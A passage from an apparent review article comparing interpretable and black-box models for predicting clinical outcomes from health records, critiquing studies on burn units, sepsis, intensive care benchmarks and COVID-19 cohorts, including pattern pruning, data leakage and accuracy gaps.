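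Restricting the features to recent patterns didn't reduce accuracy overall, although every frequent recent pattern is also a frequent pattern. The restriction changes what a feature means. A feature for "high creatinine" is 1 only if the patient's creatinine was high recently. Without the restriction, it is also 1 if their creatinine was high three years ago and has been normal since.

Pruning reduced accuracy least for HIT, perhaps because a low platelet count alone identified 85% of the cases. Of the patients with a low count, 78% were cases. For kidney disease, each of the three best patterns covered only 17% to 21% of cases, though 95% to 97% of the patients with each pattern had the disease. (Half the patients in every task were cases, so the 78% and the 95% to 97% would be lower on a ward.) The HIT label also came from doctors' orders for an antibody test, which they request when they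 suspect HIT. A few platelet patterns may be enough to predict the label because they reproduce the rule doctors use to order the test.

### The diagnostic odds ratio

Several other criteria compare how common a pattern is in each outcome group. An emerging pattern's frequency differs between the groups by at least a chosen factor. A jumping emerging pattern occurs in only one group. In the burn unit, a normal pH on three days followed by a very high fluid balance occurred in 11 of the 87 patients who died (12.6%) and 13 of the 378 who survived (3.4%). The ratio is 3.7, so this is an emerging pattern if the chosen factor is 3. It is not a jumping one, because it occurs in both groups.

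The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) makes a similar comparison with odds. It is the odds of having the pattern among patients who died, divided by the same odds among survivors. The counts for the burn pattern, with and without the fluid balance, are:

| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pH on three days | 43 | 236 |
| All other patients | 44 | 142 |
| Normal pH on three days, then very high fluid balance | 11 | 13 |
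| All other patients | 76 | 365 |

The DOR for normal pH alone is (43 ÷ 44) ÷ (236 ÷ 142) = 0.59. A value below 1 means the pattern is associated with survival. Adding the fluid balance raises the DOR to (11 ÷ 76) ÷ (13 ÷ 365) = 4.06, so the pattern is now associated with death.

Casanova and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval as DOR^(1 ± 1.96/X). X² is (n − 1)(ad − bc)² divided by the product of the four row and column totals, where n is the number of patients and a, b, c and d are the four counts. The interval is 0.37 to 0.94 for the shorter pattern and 1.85 to 8.92 for the longer one. Neither interval includes 1 and they don't overlap, so the change in direction would be unlikely to be chance if these were the only two patterns tested. But others were tested too, and if none of 330,000 patterns had any connection with survival, about 16,500 would still be expected to pass a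 95% test.

A high DOR also doesn't make a pattern useful on its own. The pattern with a DOR of 4.06 covers only 11 of the 87 deaths. Small counts can produce extreme DORs. The pattern of high urine output and low fluid intake occurred in ten patients, all of whom died, so the formula divides by zero. Adding 0.5 to the empty cell gives a DOR of 98, with an interval from 24 to 397.

### Four selection rules in a burn unit

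In their 2022 study, Casanova and colleagues tested four ways of selecting patterns by DOR. The records covered six variables, measured daily for five days: fluid intake, urine output, fluid balance, pH, bicarbonate and base excess (a measure of acid–base balance). They divided the values into states in two ways, with an expert's clinical cut points and with an automatic method that preserves correlations between variables. They then mined survivors and non-survivors separately and applied one of these rules:

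- **Threshold:** keep patterns with a DOR above 16 or below 0.08. A stricter version uses 32 and 0.04.
- **Change in DOR:** keep a pattern and its extension if the extra item changes the DOR enough. They first convert each DOR to DOR ÷ (DOR + 1), then require a rise of more than 0.25 or a fall of more than 0.30.
- **Separate intervals:** keep a pattern and its extension if their confidence intervals don't overlap and neither includes 1.
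- **Both:** require a large enough change in DOR and separate intervals.

The extension with very high fluid balance fails the threshold rule, because 4.06 is below 16, but passes the others. Adding the fluid balance raises the converted value from 0.37 to 0.80. Casanova and colleagues call this value a risk probability, but it isn't the patient's risk of dying, which was 46% in this group.

Each of the last three rules has two versions, one that keeps every qualifying extension and one that keeps only the best extension of each pattern. For comparison, the study also selected jumping emerging patterns. It then trained two readable models, a decision tree and a rule learner, on the surviving patterns, and each final model used a handful of them. The table gives the AUROC of each model, with its number of patterns in brackets. Before pruning, the clinical cut points produced 329,950 patterns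 at 8% support, and the automatic ones produced 785,489 at 12%.

| Selection rule | Clinical: kept | Tree | Rules | Automatic: kept | Tree | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping patterns | 4,931 | 0.782 (17) | 0.777 (15) | 22,940 | 0.796 (12) | 0.833 (12) |
| Threshold, 16 | 14,424 | 0.759 (18) | 0.720 (12) | 65,564 | 0.796 (12) | 0.816 (12) |
| Threshold, 32 | 5,798 | 0.767 (17) | 0.801 (14) | 16,272 | 0.796 (12) | 0.822 (14) |
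| Change, all | 10,655 | 0.773 (21) | 0.600 (8) | 9,907 | 0.788 (12) | 0.831 (8) |
| Change, best | 8,781 | 0.783 (21) | 0.569 (5) | 8,173 | 0.764 (12) | 0.767 (5) |
| Intervals, all | 2,195 | 0.741 (16) | 0.641 (13) | 6,418 | 0.786 (11) | 0.793 (14) |
| Intervals, best | 1,856 | 0.739 (16) | 0.700 (16) | 5,228 | 0.812 (11) | 0.788 (15) |
| Both, all | 701 | 0.743 (13) | 0.622 (12) | 1,397 | 0.820 (12) | 0.795 (16) |
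| Both, best | 504 | 0.770 (13) | 0.614 (14) | 1,212 | 0.812 (12) | 0.759 (15) |

Pruning patterns made little difference to the decision tree. With clinical cut points, its AUROC was 0.782 with 4,931 patterns available and 0.770 with 504. With automatic cut points, it did slightly better with 1,397 patterns than with 65,564. The rule learner's AUROC, however, fell from 0.777 to about 0.62 with clinical cut points and the strictest pruning rules. Casanova and colleagues attribute this drop to pattern length. Jumping patterns most often had six items, while stricter pruning tended to keep patterns of about four, which are easier to read but more often fit both survivors and patients who died.

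The model they recommend as the best compromise has 5 patterns with 20 items in total and scores 0.767, with a sensitivity of 97.09% and a specificity of 56.32%. In this study the "positive" outcome is survival, so specificity is the share of deaths that the model predicted. It predicted 49 of the 87 deaths and wrongly predicted death for 11 of the 378 survivors.

Models with slightly more patterns did considerably better. Under the same rule but with all extensions kept, a set of 8 patterns with 26 items had an AUROC of 0.831 and predicted 54 of the deaths. At 14% support, a tree with 7 patterns and 28 items scored 0.808. The highest score in the study was 0.866, from 10 jumping patterns with 35 items, which predicted 64 of the deaths. The recommended model has two to five fewer patterns than these models, and its AUROC is between 0.04 and 0.10 lower.

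It also uses the automatic cut points, which clinicians find harder to interpret. With clinical cut points, the shortest recommended list has 13 patterns with 55 items and an AUROC of 0.770. The clinical cut points therefore required nearly three times as many items as the automatic ones for about the same accuracy. The highest AUROC with clinical cut points was 0.801, with 14 patterns.

### Did the burn study test on new patients?

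All of these scores are probably too high. The study describes mining and selecting patterns by outcome as earlier steps, and mentions tenfold cross-validation only for evaluating the classifiers. The pattern counts also refer to all 465 patients. If the researchers selected the patterns once using all of these patients, the test patients' outcomes influenced the selection, and this leakage raised the scores.

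Selecting patterns using all patients, including the test group, benefits jumping patterns most. Suppose a pattern occurs in nine patients who died, all in the training group, and in one survivor in the test group. A researcher who looked only at the training group would keep it as a jumping pattern, and the model could then wrongly predict that the survivor would die. A researcher who looked at all patients would see the survivor and discard the pattern. All twelve models built from jumping patterns had a sensitivity of exactly 100%, meaning that none wrongly predicted death for any of the 378 survivors. Selecting patterns this way would produce such a result, which is unlikely to hold for new patients.

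Casanova and colleagues argue that their models don't seem to overfit, because the lowest support thresholds didn't give the best results. But leakage can raise scores at every threshold, so this result doesn't rule out leakage. The 0.10 gap between the best jumping model and the recommended one may therefore be partly artificial. The comparison between 5 and 8 patterns is fairer, because both sets came from the same rule and cut points.

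The difference between 49 and 54 predicted deaths could also be due to chance, since with 87 deaths the standard error of a 56% detection rate is about 5 percentage points. The study reports 108 models, and the highest of that many noisy scores is usually partly luck. For jumping patterns with automatic cut points, the rule learner's AUROC was 0.711 at 16% support, 0.866 at 14% and 0.833 at 12%. The change from 16% to 14% support made more difference than the choice between the recommended model and the best one.

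The 2024 study by Casanova and colleagues uses the same patients and clinical cut points but prunes much more heavily, reducing 329,950 patterns to 163. It builds no classifier, so it can't show whether this preserves accuracy. It keeps a pattern and its extension only if one is significantly associated with survival and the other with death, as in the example with normal pH and high fluid balance. The aim was to find surprising changes for clinicians to review.

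A classifier limited to these 163 patterns would probably lose accuracy. Before this last step, the study had 1,267 extensions that differed significantly from the pattern they extended. In 1,156 of them, a pattern already associated with death became more or less strongly associated with it. The new rule discards all of these because the direction of the association doesn't change. These extensions may not surprise a clinician, but a model needs to distinguish a patient with a 30% risk from one with a 90% risk.

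Keeping at least one pattern for every patient who died doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the 2022 study, a set of 198 patterns met this condition, but the models built from it scored only 0.694 and 0.597. Many survivors also had these patterns.

### From 5 to 272 features in sepsis

*Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet, 2026), the source of "Min(EtCO2) where Calcium > 8.075", reports scores for more feature-set sizes. The study used data from 3,940 MIMIC-III patients, with 34 variables measured every hour. Its software builds summaries such as a minimum, maximum or standard deviation, often limited to hours when another variable is above or below some value. The user chooses only how many candidate summaries to build.

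The software then prunes the candidates in two steps. It first drops any that don't predict the outcome well enough to justify their complexity, then selects a smaller set for a naive Bayes classifier. The classifier starts from how common sepsis is and multiplies in the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. Redundant features are harmful because the classifier counts the same evidence twice. Suppose half the patients have sepsis, and a feature's value is three times as common among them as among the other patients. A patient with that value has 3 to 1 odds of sepsis, or a 75% risk. If the model also includes an exact copy of the feature, it calculates odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% risk. The software can give each feature a weight between 0 and 1, used as an exponent on that feature's evidence. With a weight of 0.5 on each copy, the odds return to 3 to 1.

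| Candidates built | Passed first step | Features in model | Training AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.877 | 0.853 |
| 100 | 86 | 44 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 | 872 | 98 | 0.992 | 0.971 |
| 10,000 | 8,849 | 198 | 0.997 | 0.975 |
| 100,000 | 72,331 | 272 | 0.999 | 0.974 |

Going from 5 features to 44 added 0.114 to the test AUROC, or about 0.003 per feature. The next 54 features added only 0.004 in total. Going from 198 to 272 features raised the training score but slightly lowered the test score, which suggests that the extra features mostly fitted noise.

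Using a short list probably loses less accuracy than the gap between 5 and 44 features suggests, because the number of candidates also changed. The five features came from a pool of only ten. The best five from a pool of 100,000 might score much higher than 0.853, but the researchers didn't test this. To measure the effect of pruning alone, they would have to build one large pool and select 5, 10, 20 and 40 features from it.

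Lemaire and colleagues also compared the 98-feature model with six others:

| Model | Features used | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (a transformer trained in advance to handle tables) | 1,000 | 0.988 |
| XGBoost | 607 | 0.985 |
| CatBoost (also boosted trees) | 860 | 0.985 |
| Naive Bayes | 98 | 0.983 |
| Random forest | 996 | 0.982 |
| LSTM | 34 raw variables | 0.945 |
| Neural network | 1,000 | 0.934 |

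Every model except the LSTM received the constructed features, so the comparison suggests that a simple learner with 98 of them loses little against opaque learners that can use all 1,000. The gap is between 0.002 and 0.005 for the top three. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether the features lose information from the raw record. Only the LSTM used the raw series, and it scored lower, but Lemaire and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test networks designed for irregular sepsis data.

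Even the small gap between naive Bayes and XGBoost is uncertain, because the paper reports two test scores for naive Bayes with 98 features, 0.971 in the table of model sizes and 0.983 in the comparison. The corresponding training scores are nearly identical. With the lower test score, naive Bayes would be 0.014 behind XGBoost instead of 0.002. The two test scores differ by more than any two of the top five models do.

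The timing of the predictions is also unclear. The dataset has twelve hourly measurements per patient, from six hours before the onset of sepsis to five hours after. According to the method section, a prediction one hour ahead can use the six measurements before onset, and a prediction three hours ahead can use four. But the results tables don't give the horizon for the scores. If the model used any measurements from after onset, it was partly detecting sepsis that had already begun.

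The patients were also easier to study than those on a ward, because the cohort was balanced between the two classes and included only patients with complete hourly series. The researchers dropped variables missing more than 20% of their values. Lemaire and colleagues say performance and calibration may differ where records are less complete or sepsis is less common. They cite AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91 for commercial sepsis systems, though for different patients and prediction horizons. The scores near 0.98 are therefore a poor guide to performance in practice. The flattening of the curve is more credible because all five models in the first table were tested on the same cohort.

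### Where the accuracy curve bends

In the sepsis data, accuracy stops improving much somewhere between 5 and 44 features. In the burn data, this seems to happen between 5 and about 10 patterns, though leakage or chance may have affected that result. Batal and colleagues compared the full set only with a set of 50 patterns. Those 50 captured most of the gain in accuracy, but the diabetes models still scored about 0.01 lower than with the full set.

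Coverage, the share of patients with a disease who have at least one of the patterns, explains much of this. Suppose each pattern occurs in 20% of these patients, as the kidney patterns roughly did, and the patterns occur independently. Then n patterns cover 1 − 0.8ⁿ of the patients, which is 67% with 5 patterns, 89% with 10 and 99% with 20, so patterns beyond the 20th add almost no coverage. But if the patterns are near-copies, 50 of them may cover few more patients than the first one did. This is why a list of 50 patterns chosen one by one could do worse than the latest states alone.

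Accuracy should therefore level off after only a few patterns when one process dominates the outcome, as falling platelets do in HIT, and after more patterns when patients reach the same outcome in many different ways. It should also level off later in large cohorts, because they have enough data to estimate the weights of more patterns. In small cohorts, the extra patterns mostly add estimation error.

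The type of pattern can matter more than the number, because keeping more patterns won't help if the candidate patterns don't capture what distinguishes the patients. *Temporal Pattern Detection to Predict Adverse Events in Critical Care* compared several types for predicting acute kidney injury. The last recorded values gave an accuracy of 58.1%, barely better than predicting injury for everyone, since 57% of the patients had it. Symbolic patterns reached 70.6%, and a combination of local and global structural patterns reached 81.3%.

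People can comfortably read a list of about five to ten patterns at most, which is at or just before the bend in the accuracy curve in these studies. Allowing a few more patterns may recover much of the lost accuracy, as the 8-pattern model did in the burn unit. To test this, researchers would need to mine the patterns again within each training group, prune the same pool to a range of sizes, and test every size on the same new patients. Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues plotted a similar curve for deaths in intensive care, using the number of coefficients instead of patterns.

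## What do comparisons in intensive care find?

Most direct comparisons come from intensive care, because its units measure patients more often than other wards do and several have released their records to researchers. The black-box model usually scores higher, most often by 0.01 to 0.05 in AUROC. The interpretable model often had less information as well, so it is hard to establish how much of that gap is due to interpretability.

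### The 2019 benchmark

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared logistic regression on their 714 hand-built summaries with six versions of an LSTM, using four tasks from the MIMIC-III database. For predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.848 and the best LSTM 0.870. The gap was wider, at 0.870 against 0.911, when the models predicted every hour whether the patient would die within the next 24 hours. For recognising 25 conditions, such as pneumonia and shock, from the record of the whole stay, the average AUROC was 0.739 against 0.776. The last task was to predict the remaining time in intensive care, divided into ten bands. Logistic regression scored a kappa of 0.402 and the best LSTM 0.451, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

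The mortality gap is the least certain of the four because the test set contained only 374 deaths. Harutyunyan and colleagues resampled the test set 10,000 times to see how much the result depended on which patients it included. The standard LSTM beat logistic regression in 84% of the resamples, below the 95% they required, and two other versions also fell short. The best version beat logistic regression in nearly all of them, but it had also been trained on the labels of the other three tasks, which logistic regression had not. The best LSTM trained on mortality alone scored 0.862, which was 0.014 above logistic regression. The second version of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, calculated from the first 24 hours, scored 0.777.

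Chance can't explain the gap on the hourly task, which looks larger in AUPRC (0.214 against 0.344). The choice of summaries may explain part of it. Harutyunyan and colleagues' shortest recent window was the last tenth of the record so far, which is 20 hours long at hour 200, and none of their six statistics is the latest value. A patient whose blood pressure has just collapsed can have the same minimum in that window as one whose pressure fell 15 hours ago and recovered. The LSTM receives the latest hour directly. Adding each variable's latest value would be an easy fix and would also make the features more readable.

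Other work on the same database suggests that recurrent networks have only a modest advantage. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Bellamy and colleagues in which these networks only slightly outperformed logistic regression. Scores on the mortality benchmark have also risen slowly. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) trained an LSTM on the measurements and a transformer on the clinical notes. The better of the two reached 0.876, and a logistic regression that combined their predictions reached 0.891. They call the combination transparent because a doctor can see how much the notes and the measurements each contributed to a prediction. This transparency is limited to the final step, because the LSTM and the transformer are both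 black boxes.

### Summaries that learn their own windows

Johnson and colleagues let the training procedure choose the window for each summary, instead of fixing it in advance. The difficulty is that most training methods work by making small adjustments and checking whether the predictions improve. If a window has a hard edge, a small change in its length usually changes nothing, because no reading enters or leaves. They therefore gave each hour a weight between 0 and 1:

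wₜ = σ((t − T + C) ÷ τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the hour of the reading, T is the prediction time (hour 24), C is the length of the window in hours, and τ, which is 0.1 in the study, sets how sharp the window's edge is. If C is 6, the weight is σ(10) ≈ 0.99995 at hour 19, 0.5 at hour 18 and 0.00005 at hour 17. The mean over the window is the weighted average of the readings. Training adjusts C together with the regression coefficients, under a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero.

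Thresholds work the same way. In a feature such as "share of time above φ", each reading counts as σ((x − φ) ÷ τ) instead of 0 or 1, with x and φ in standard deviations. A reading 0.1 standard deviations above the threshold counts as 0.73, and one 0.1 below it counts as 0.27. A clinician who counts the hours with oxygen saturation below 92.36% can therefore get a slightly different number from the model's.

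The same 15 features were the most important across different splits and starting values. The window lengths were less stable, and some depended on the starting values. The sharp edge of the windows may be one reason, because when τ is small, training gets little signal unless the edge is already near a reading. Johnson and colleagues advise starting from windows that make clinical sense.

These are the results for the 11,035 patients:

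| Model | Test AUROC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, values at hour 24 only | 0.863 | 0.008 |
| Logistic regression, all hourly values | 0.867 | 0.012 |
| Logistic regression, summaries of the full 24 hours | 0.882 | 0.006 |
| Logistic regression, summaries with learned windows | 0.887 | 0.006 |
| LSTM, all hourly values | 0.900 | 0.022 |

Giving logistic regression 24 hours of raw values instead of one added only 0.004. The learned summaries added another 0.020, which is 60% of the 0.033 gap between logistic regression on raw values and the LSTM. Summaries of the full 24 hours would have recovered 45% of that gap, so most of the benefit came from using summaries and a smaller part from learning the windows. Some of the strongest predictors weren't temporal. Age had by far the largest coefficient (14.9), followed by the latest blood urea nitrogen (6.2), a marker of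 kidney function.

Johnson and colleagues describe their model's accuracy as "comparable" to the LSTM's, which is fair if it means that the study found no clear difference between the two. Treating the two standard errors as independent, the difference of 0.013 has a standard error of about 0.023, so the LSTM could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 worse to 0.06 better. But by the same test, logistic regression on raw values, the baseline that the summaries were supposed to improve on, is also comparable to the LSTM, because that difference is 0.033 with a standard error of 0.025. All the models used the same five splits, so reporting the difference within each split would probably have given a clearer answer.

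The number of deaths, which limits how precise any of these scores can be, is also uncertain. The paper gives a death rate of 15.23%, but its cohort description lists emergency admissions as 96.25% of patients who died, 83.22% of survivors and 84.46% of all patients. Those percentages are only possible together if about 9.5% of patients died, which would mean roughly 1,050 deaths instead of 1,680.

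Johnson and colleagues tested how much accuracy each regression would lose with fewer features by keeping its largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero. For any given number of remaining coefficients, the model with summaries scored higher than logistic regression on raw values. This supports the idea that the summaries concentrate the useful information in fewer features, but the test was biased towards the summaries. The raw-value model had a ridge penalty, which tends to spread weight across similar inputs, such as heart rate at hours 22, 23 and 24. Deleting all but one of these removes most of the effect of heart rate. A penalty that selects a few inputs would have made a fairer baseline, and refitting after each deletion would have shown how well a short list of features can perform.

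### Early warning in Bern

In *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) gave summaries to a black-box learner, which Johnson and colleagues never did. Their data cover about 33,900 patients at a Swiss hospital, with most bedside readings recorded every two minutes and resampled to every five. For each numerical variable, they computed the minimum, maximum and mean so far, plus the share of time points with a reading. They gave these and the current values to LightGBM, a form of gradient-boosted trees.

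The tasks included predicting, 24 hours after admission, whether the patient would die. In two others, the models predicted every five minutes whether circulatory or respiratory failure would begin within 12 hours. Circulatory failure was defined as lactate above 2 mmol/L with either a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg or use of a drug to support blood pressure. Respiratory failure was defined by the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air supplied. Another task was to predict urine output over the next two hours, with the error measured in ml per kg of body weight per hour.

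| Model | Input | Death, AUROC | Death, AUPRC | Circulatory failure, AUPRC | Respiratory failure, AUPRC | Urine output, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Current values | 0.890 | 0.581 | 0.356 | 0.493 | – |
| LightGBM | Current values | 0.888 | 0.546 | 0.435 | 0.542 | 0.45 |
| LightGBM | Current values and summaries | 0.905 | 0.626 | 0.439 | 0.557 | 0.45 |
| LSTM | Full sequence | 0.903 | 0.600 | 0.364 | 0.516 | 0.50 |
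| Transformer | Full sequence | 0.908 | 0.610 | 0.421 | 0.537 | 0.48 |

Interpretable summary features did not measurably reduce accuracy when used with LightGBM, an opaque model. LightGBM with these features had a higher AUPRC than every neural network on all three classification tasks in the table, and its AUROC for death was within 0.003 of the transformer's. The features are simple enough for clinicians to understand.

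The first two rows differ only in the learner, because both models received only the current values. Logistic regression did slightly better than LightGBM at predicting death but much worse in AUPRC for circulatory failure. One possible reason is the amount of data. The models had 10,525 training examples for death and 14 million for circulatory failure, though many of the 14 million came from the same patients. Another is the definition of circulatory failure, which combines thresholds with "and" and "or". Trees can reproduce such a rule directly, while a logistic regression on the raw values can't. Adding readable yes-or-no features for the thresholds and their combinations might close much of the gap, but Yèche and colleagues didn't give logistic regression any engineered features.

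This difference is barely visible in AUROC, which was 0.969 for logistic regression and 0.977 for LightGBM in predicting circulatory failure. Only 1.4% of the time points were positive, so a model can produce many false alarms for each correct one and still have an AUROC near 1. Staff on a ward have to respond to each alarm, so they would notice the fall in AUPRC from 0.439 to 0.356 more.

The neural networks also made little use of the history they received. When Yèche and colleagues limited the transformer to the last hour of data, its scores for the two early warnings didn't fall. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole series, lost accuracy only when given less than six hours. Older data may contain little information about the next 12 hours. Yèche and colleagues also suspect that the networks learn poorly from sequences of up to 2,016 steps,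 in which case a better network could still reveal a gap.

### The same record in different forms

*Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) gave models the same records in three forms. The first was an hourly grid with missing values filled in, used by four kinds of neural network. The second was a stream of time-stamped events, such as test results or prescriptions. The third was the same events written as sentences, used by language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

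Two models used the event stream. One was XGBoost on counts of how often each event occurred, and the other was CLMBR, the pre-trained transformer from Wornow and colleagues. The tasks were death and 25 conditions in intensive care (MIMIC-IV), and readmission within 30 days and pancreatic cancer within a year (EHRSHOT). The AUROCs were:

| Model | Death | 25 conditions | Readmission | Pancreatic cancer |
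|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network on the hourly grid | 0.806 | 0.700 | 0.666 | 0.636 |
| XGBoost on event counts | 0.830 | 0.848 | 0.685 | 0.781 |
| CLMBR on the event stream | 0.857 | 0.782 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

Counts discard the order and timing of events, yet they beat every network that used the hourly grid, and beat CLMBR on two of the four tasks. This doesn't show that order is worthless, because the grid left out any variable missing from more than 90% of the time slots, while the counts covered everything. In a separate test, the hourly networks did best on the intensive care tasks without variables missing more than about 95% to 97.5% of the time, but did best on the EHRSHOT tasks with every variable included. The benchmark's explanation is that doctors outside intensive care order only essential tests, so even a rare one is informative.

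The language models gave yes-or-no answers, so the benchmark scored them by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1. The best language model scored 0.254 for death, just ahead of every other model, but that lead means little because F1 depends heavily on the threshold. CLMBR had the best AUROC for death but an F1 of only 0.241 at the fixed threshold of 0.5. On the 25 conditions, the best language model scored 0.256 and XGBoost scored 0.600.

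None of these scores has a confidence interval, and at least one is odd. For readmission, CLMBR scored 0.736 after training on 16 examples but 0.691 after training on the full set. Differences of a few hundredths in this benchmark are therefore weak evidence. The benchmark also includes no simple learner, so it can test whether counts keep enough information, but not whether an interpretable model can use that information.

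Sheetrit and colleagues changed the form of the measurements used to predict which patients would return to intensive care within 30 days. Of the 15,424 stays in their data, 1,752 led to a return. A recurrent network given only the abstracted states of 17 clinical variables had an AUROC of 0.607. Adding gradients raised this to 0.626, filling gaps by interpolation before assigning the states raised it to 0.624, and doing both raised it to 0.630. The standard deviations across the five test groups were between 0.014 and 0.025, so even the largest improvement, 0.023, is about the size of the variation between groups.

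The study concludes that abstracted data work better than raw values, but all four versions used states, so the published scores don't test this. The scores do support a small benefit from adding trends to states. The trends may also have been noisier than necessary, because the formula in the methods counts any change as a rise or fall, while the study's table of definitions requires a minimum change.

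The source of the data mattered far more than its form. Using diagnosis and procedure codes, a recurrent network scored 0.693 and a random forest 0.687, while a language model that read the discharge notes scored 0.752. Adding the measurements and codes to the notes didn't help, possibly because doctors write the notes after weighing the whole stay. The cohort excluded anyone who died within 30 days, which nobody could know at discharge, so the scores may differ in practice.

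### Small cohorts and short models

*A comprehensive benchmark for COVID-19 predictive modeling using electronic health records* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 models on 361 COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in China and 4,255 from the HM Hospitales group in Spain. The test included the published 4C mortality score, which adds up points for a few patient characteristics and is short enough to use at the bedside. The score reached 0.942 in the Chinese cohort and 0.762 in the Spanish one, while the best neural networks reached 0.986 and 0.882.

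The readable models were at a disadvantage here because only the sequence models received the patient's history. The decision tree, the boosted trees and some simpler networks used only the values at the current time step. In the Spanish cohort, the single tree scored 0.797, boosted trees 0.852 and a GRU 0.879. Boosting, which added no history, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the tree and the GRU. The rest came from switching to a network that had the history, and adding a readable trend or duration to the tree models might have recovered some of it.

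In the much smaller Chinese cohort, the single tree reached 0.874, well below the 4C score's result. This fits the argument that models with little to estimate have an advantage in small samples, since the points in the 4C score were already fixed. The Chinese patients were also easier to classify. Nearly half of them died, and the data come from the first weeks of the pandemic.

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) trained logistic regression and XGBoost on 2,353 stays from the eICU database, with 191 deaths. XGBoost had a higher AUROC (0.855 against 0.823), but logistic regression had a higher AUPRC (0.345 against 0.332). The confidence intervals overlap almost completely on both measures, although the paper states that XGBoost outperformed logistic regression.

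One simple model's poor result doesn't mean that all simple models will do poorly. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) predicted length of stay from the first 24 hours of data for MIMIC-III patients aged 18 to 65. It measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in length of stay that a model explains. A LASSO regression explained 19%, a single decision tree 21% and 1,000 boosted trees 32%. Ten rules selected from the boosted trees explained 31%. Testing only the regression and the single tree against the boosted trees would have suggested that using a readable model means losing about a third of the explained variation.

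### The gaps side by side

Scores in the table are AUROC unless labeled otherwise. A negative gap means the more readable model scored higher. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores where the studies report them.

| Study and outcome | Sample | More readable model | Black-box model | Gap | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harutyunyan, death in hospital | 21,139 stays | Logistic regression, 0.848 | LSTM, 0.870 | 0.022 | 95% intervals, about ±0.02 |
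| Harutyunyan, death within 24 hours | 3.4 million hours | Logistic regression, 0.870 | LSTM, 0.911 | 0.041 | 95% intervals, ±0.003 |
| Harutyunyan, 25 conditions | 41,902 stays | Logistic regression, 0.739 | LSTM, 0.776 | 0.037 | 95% intervals, about ±0.005 |
| Harutyunyan, length of stay (kappa) | 3.5 million hours | Logistic regression, 0.402 | LSTM, 0.451 | 0.049 | 95% intervals, about ±0.002 |
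| Johnson, death in hospital | 11,035 patients | Logistic regression on learned summaries, 0.887 | LSTM, 0.900 | 0.013 | Standard errors 0.006 and 0.022 |
| Yèche, death | 14,962 stays | Logistic regression, 0.890 | Transformer, 0.908 | 0.018 | Repeat training runs only |
| Yèche, death | 14,962 stays | LightGBM with summaries, 0.905 | Transformer, 0.908 | 0.003 | Repeat training runs only |
| Yèche, circulatory failure | 20.1 million time points | Logistic regression, 0.969 | LightGBM, 0.977 | 0.008 | Repeat training runs only |
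| Yèche, respiratory failure | 8.0 million time points | Logistic regression, 0.913 | LightGBM, 0.931 | 0.018 | Repeat training runs only |
| Gao, death (China) | 361 patients | 4C score, 0.942 | AdaCare network, 0.986 | 0.045 | Standard deviations 0.026 and 0.009 |
| Gao, death (Spain) | 4,255 patients | 4C score, 0.762 | StageNet network, 0.882 | 0.120 | Standard deviations 0.041 and 0.028 |
| eICU study of 2026, death | 2,353 stays | Logistic regression, 0.823 | XGBoost, 0.855 | 0.032 | 95% intervals 0.752–0.886 and 0.796–0.906 |
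| Rule extraction, length of stay (R²) | Adults aged 18–65 | Ten rules, 0.31 | Boosted trees, 0.32 | 0.01 | None given |
| Cross-representation, death | MIMIC-IV | XGBoost on counts, 0.830 | CLMBR, 0.857 | 0.027 | None given |
| Cross-representation, 25 conditions | MIMIC-IV | XGBoost on counts, 0.848 | CLMBR, 0.782 | −0.066 | None given |
| Cross-representation, readmission | EHRSHOT | XGBoost on counts, 0.685 | CLMBR, 0.691 | 0.006 | None given |
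| Cross-representation, pancreatic cancer | EHRSHOT | XGBoost on counts, 0.781 | CLMBR, 0.706 | −0.075 | None given |

The papers report different kinds of uncertainty. Yèche and colleagues repeated the training ten times on the same patients, which shows how much a network's score varies with its random starting point but not how much it would vary with different patients. Their test set for predicting death contained about 185 deaths, so by a standard formula an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.015. That is nearly as large as the 0.018 gap between logistic regression and the transformer, although the gap is somewhat more certain than either score because both models were tested on the same patients. Harutyunyan and colleagues' intervals for hourly predictions may be too narrow if their resampling treated hours from the same patient as independent.

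Gaps don't grow steadily with cohort size, although the theory of estimation error predicts that they would if nothing else changed. For death in hospital, logistic regression was 0.032 behind the black-box model with 2,353 stays, 0.013 behind with 11,035 patients and 0.022 behind with 21,139 stays. But these studies also used different features, time windows and black-box models, so they can't establish whether a larger cohort alone would widen the gap.

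Most of the "more readable" models, including the regression on 714 summaries and the boosted trees, are also too large to read. Only the 4C score and the ten rules are short enough for a clinician to take in as a whole. The 4C score, which had fixed points and did not use the patient's history, fell 0.12 behind in Spain. The ten rules came from a model trained on the same task and lost almost no accuracy.

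## What do comparisons outside intensive care find?

Outside intensive care, records are usually sparser and cover longer periods. Someone with diabetes may have a few blood tests a year, and the outcome may be a diagnosis or death years later. The accuracy gaps between interpretable and black-box models also vary more. They range from a 0.08 AUROC lead for counts of diagnoses and drugs over a transformer to a 0.13 lead for a deep network over a model based on four groups of similar patients. One likely reason is that only some interpretable features record when things happened.

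### Time-interval patterns in diabetes

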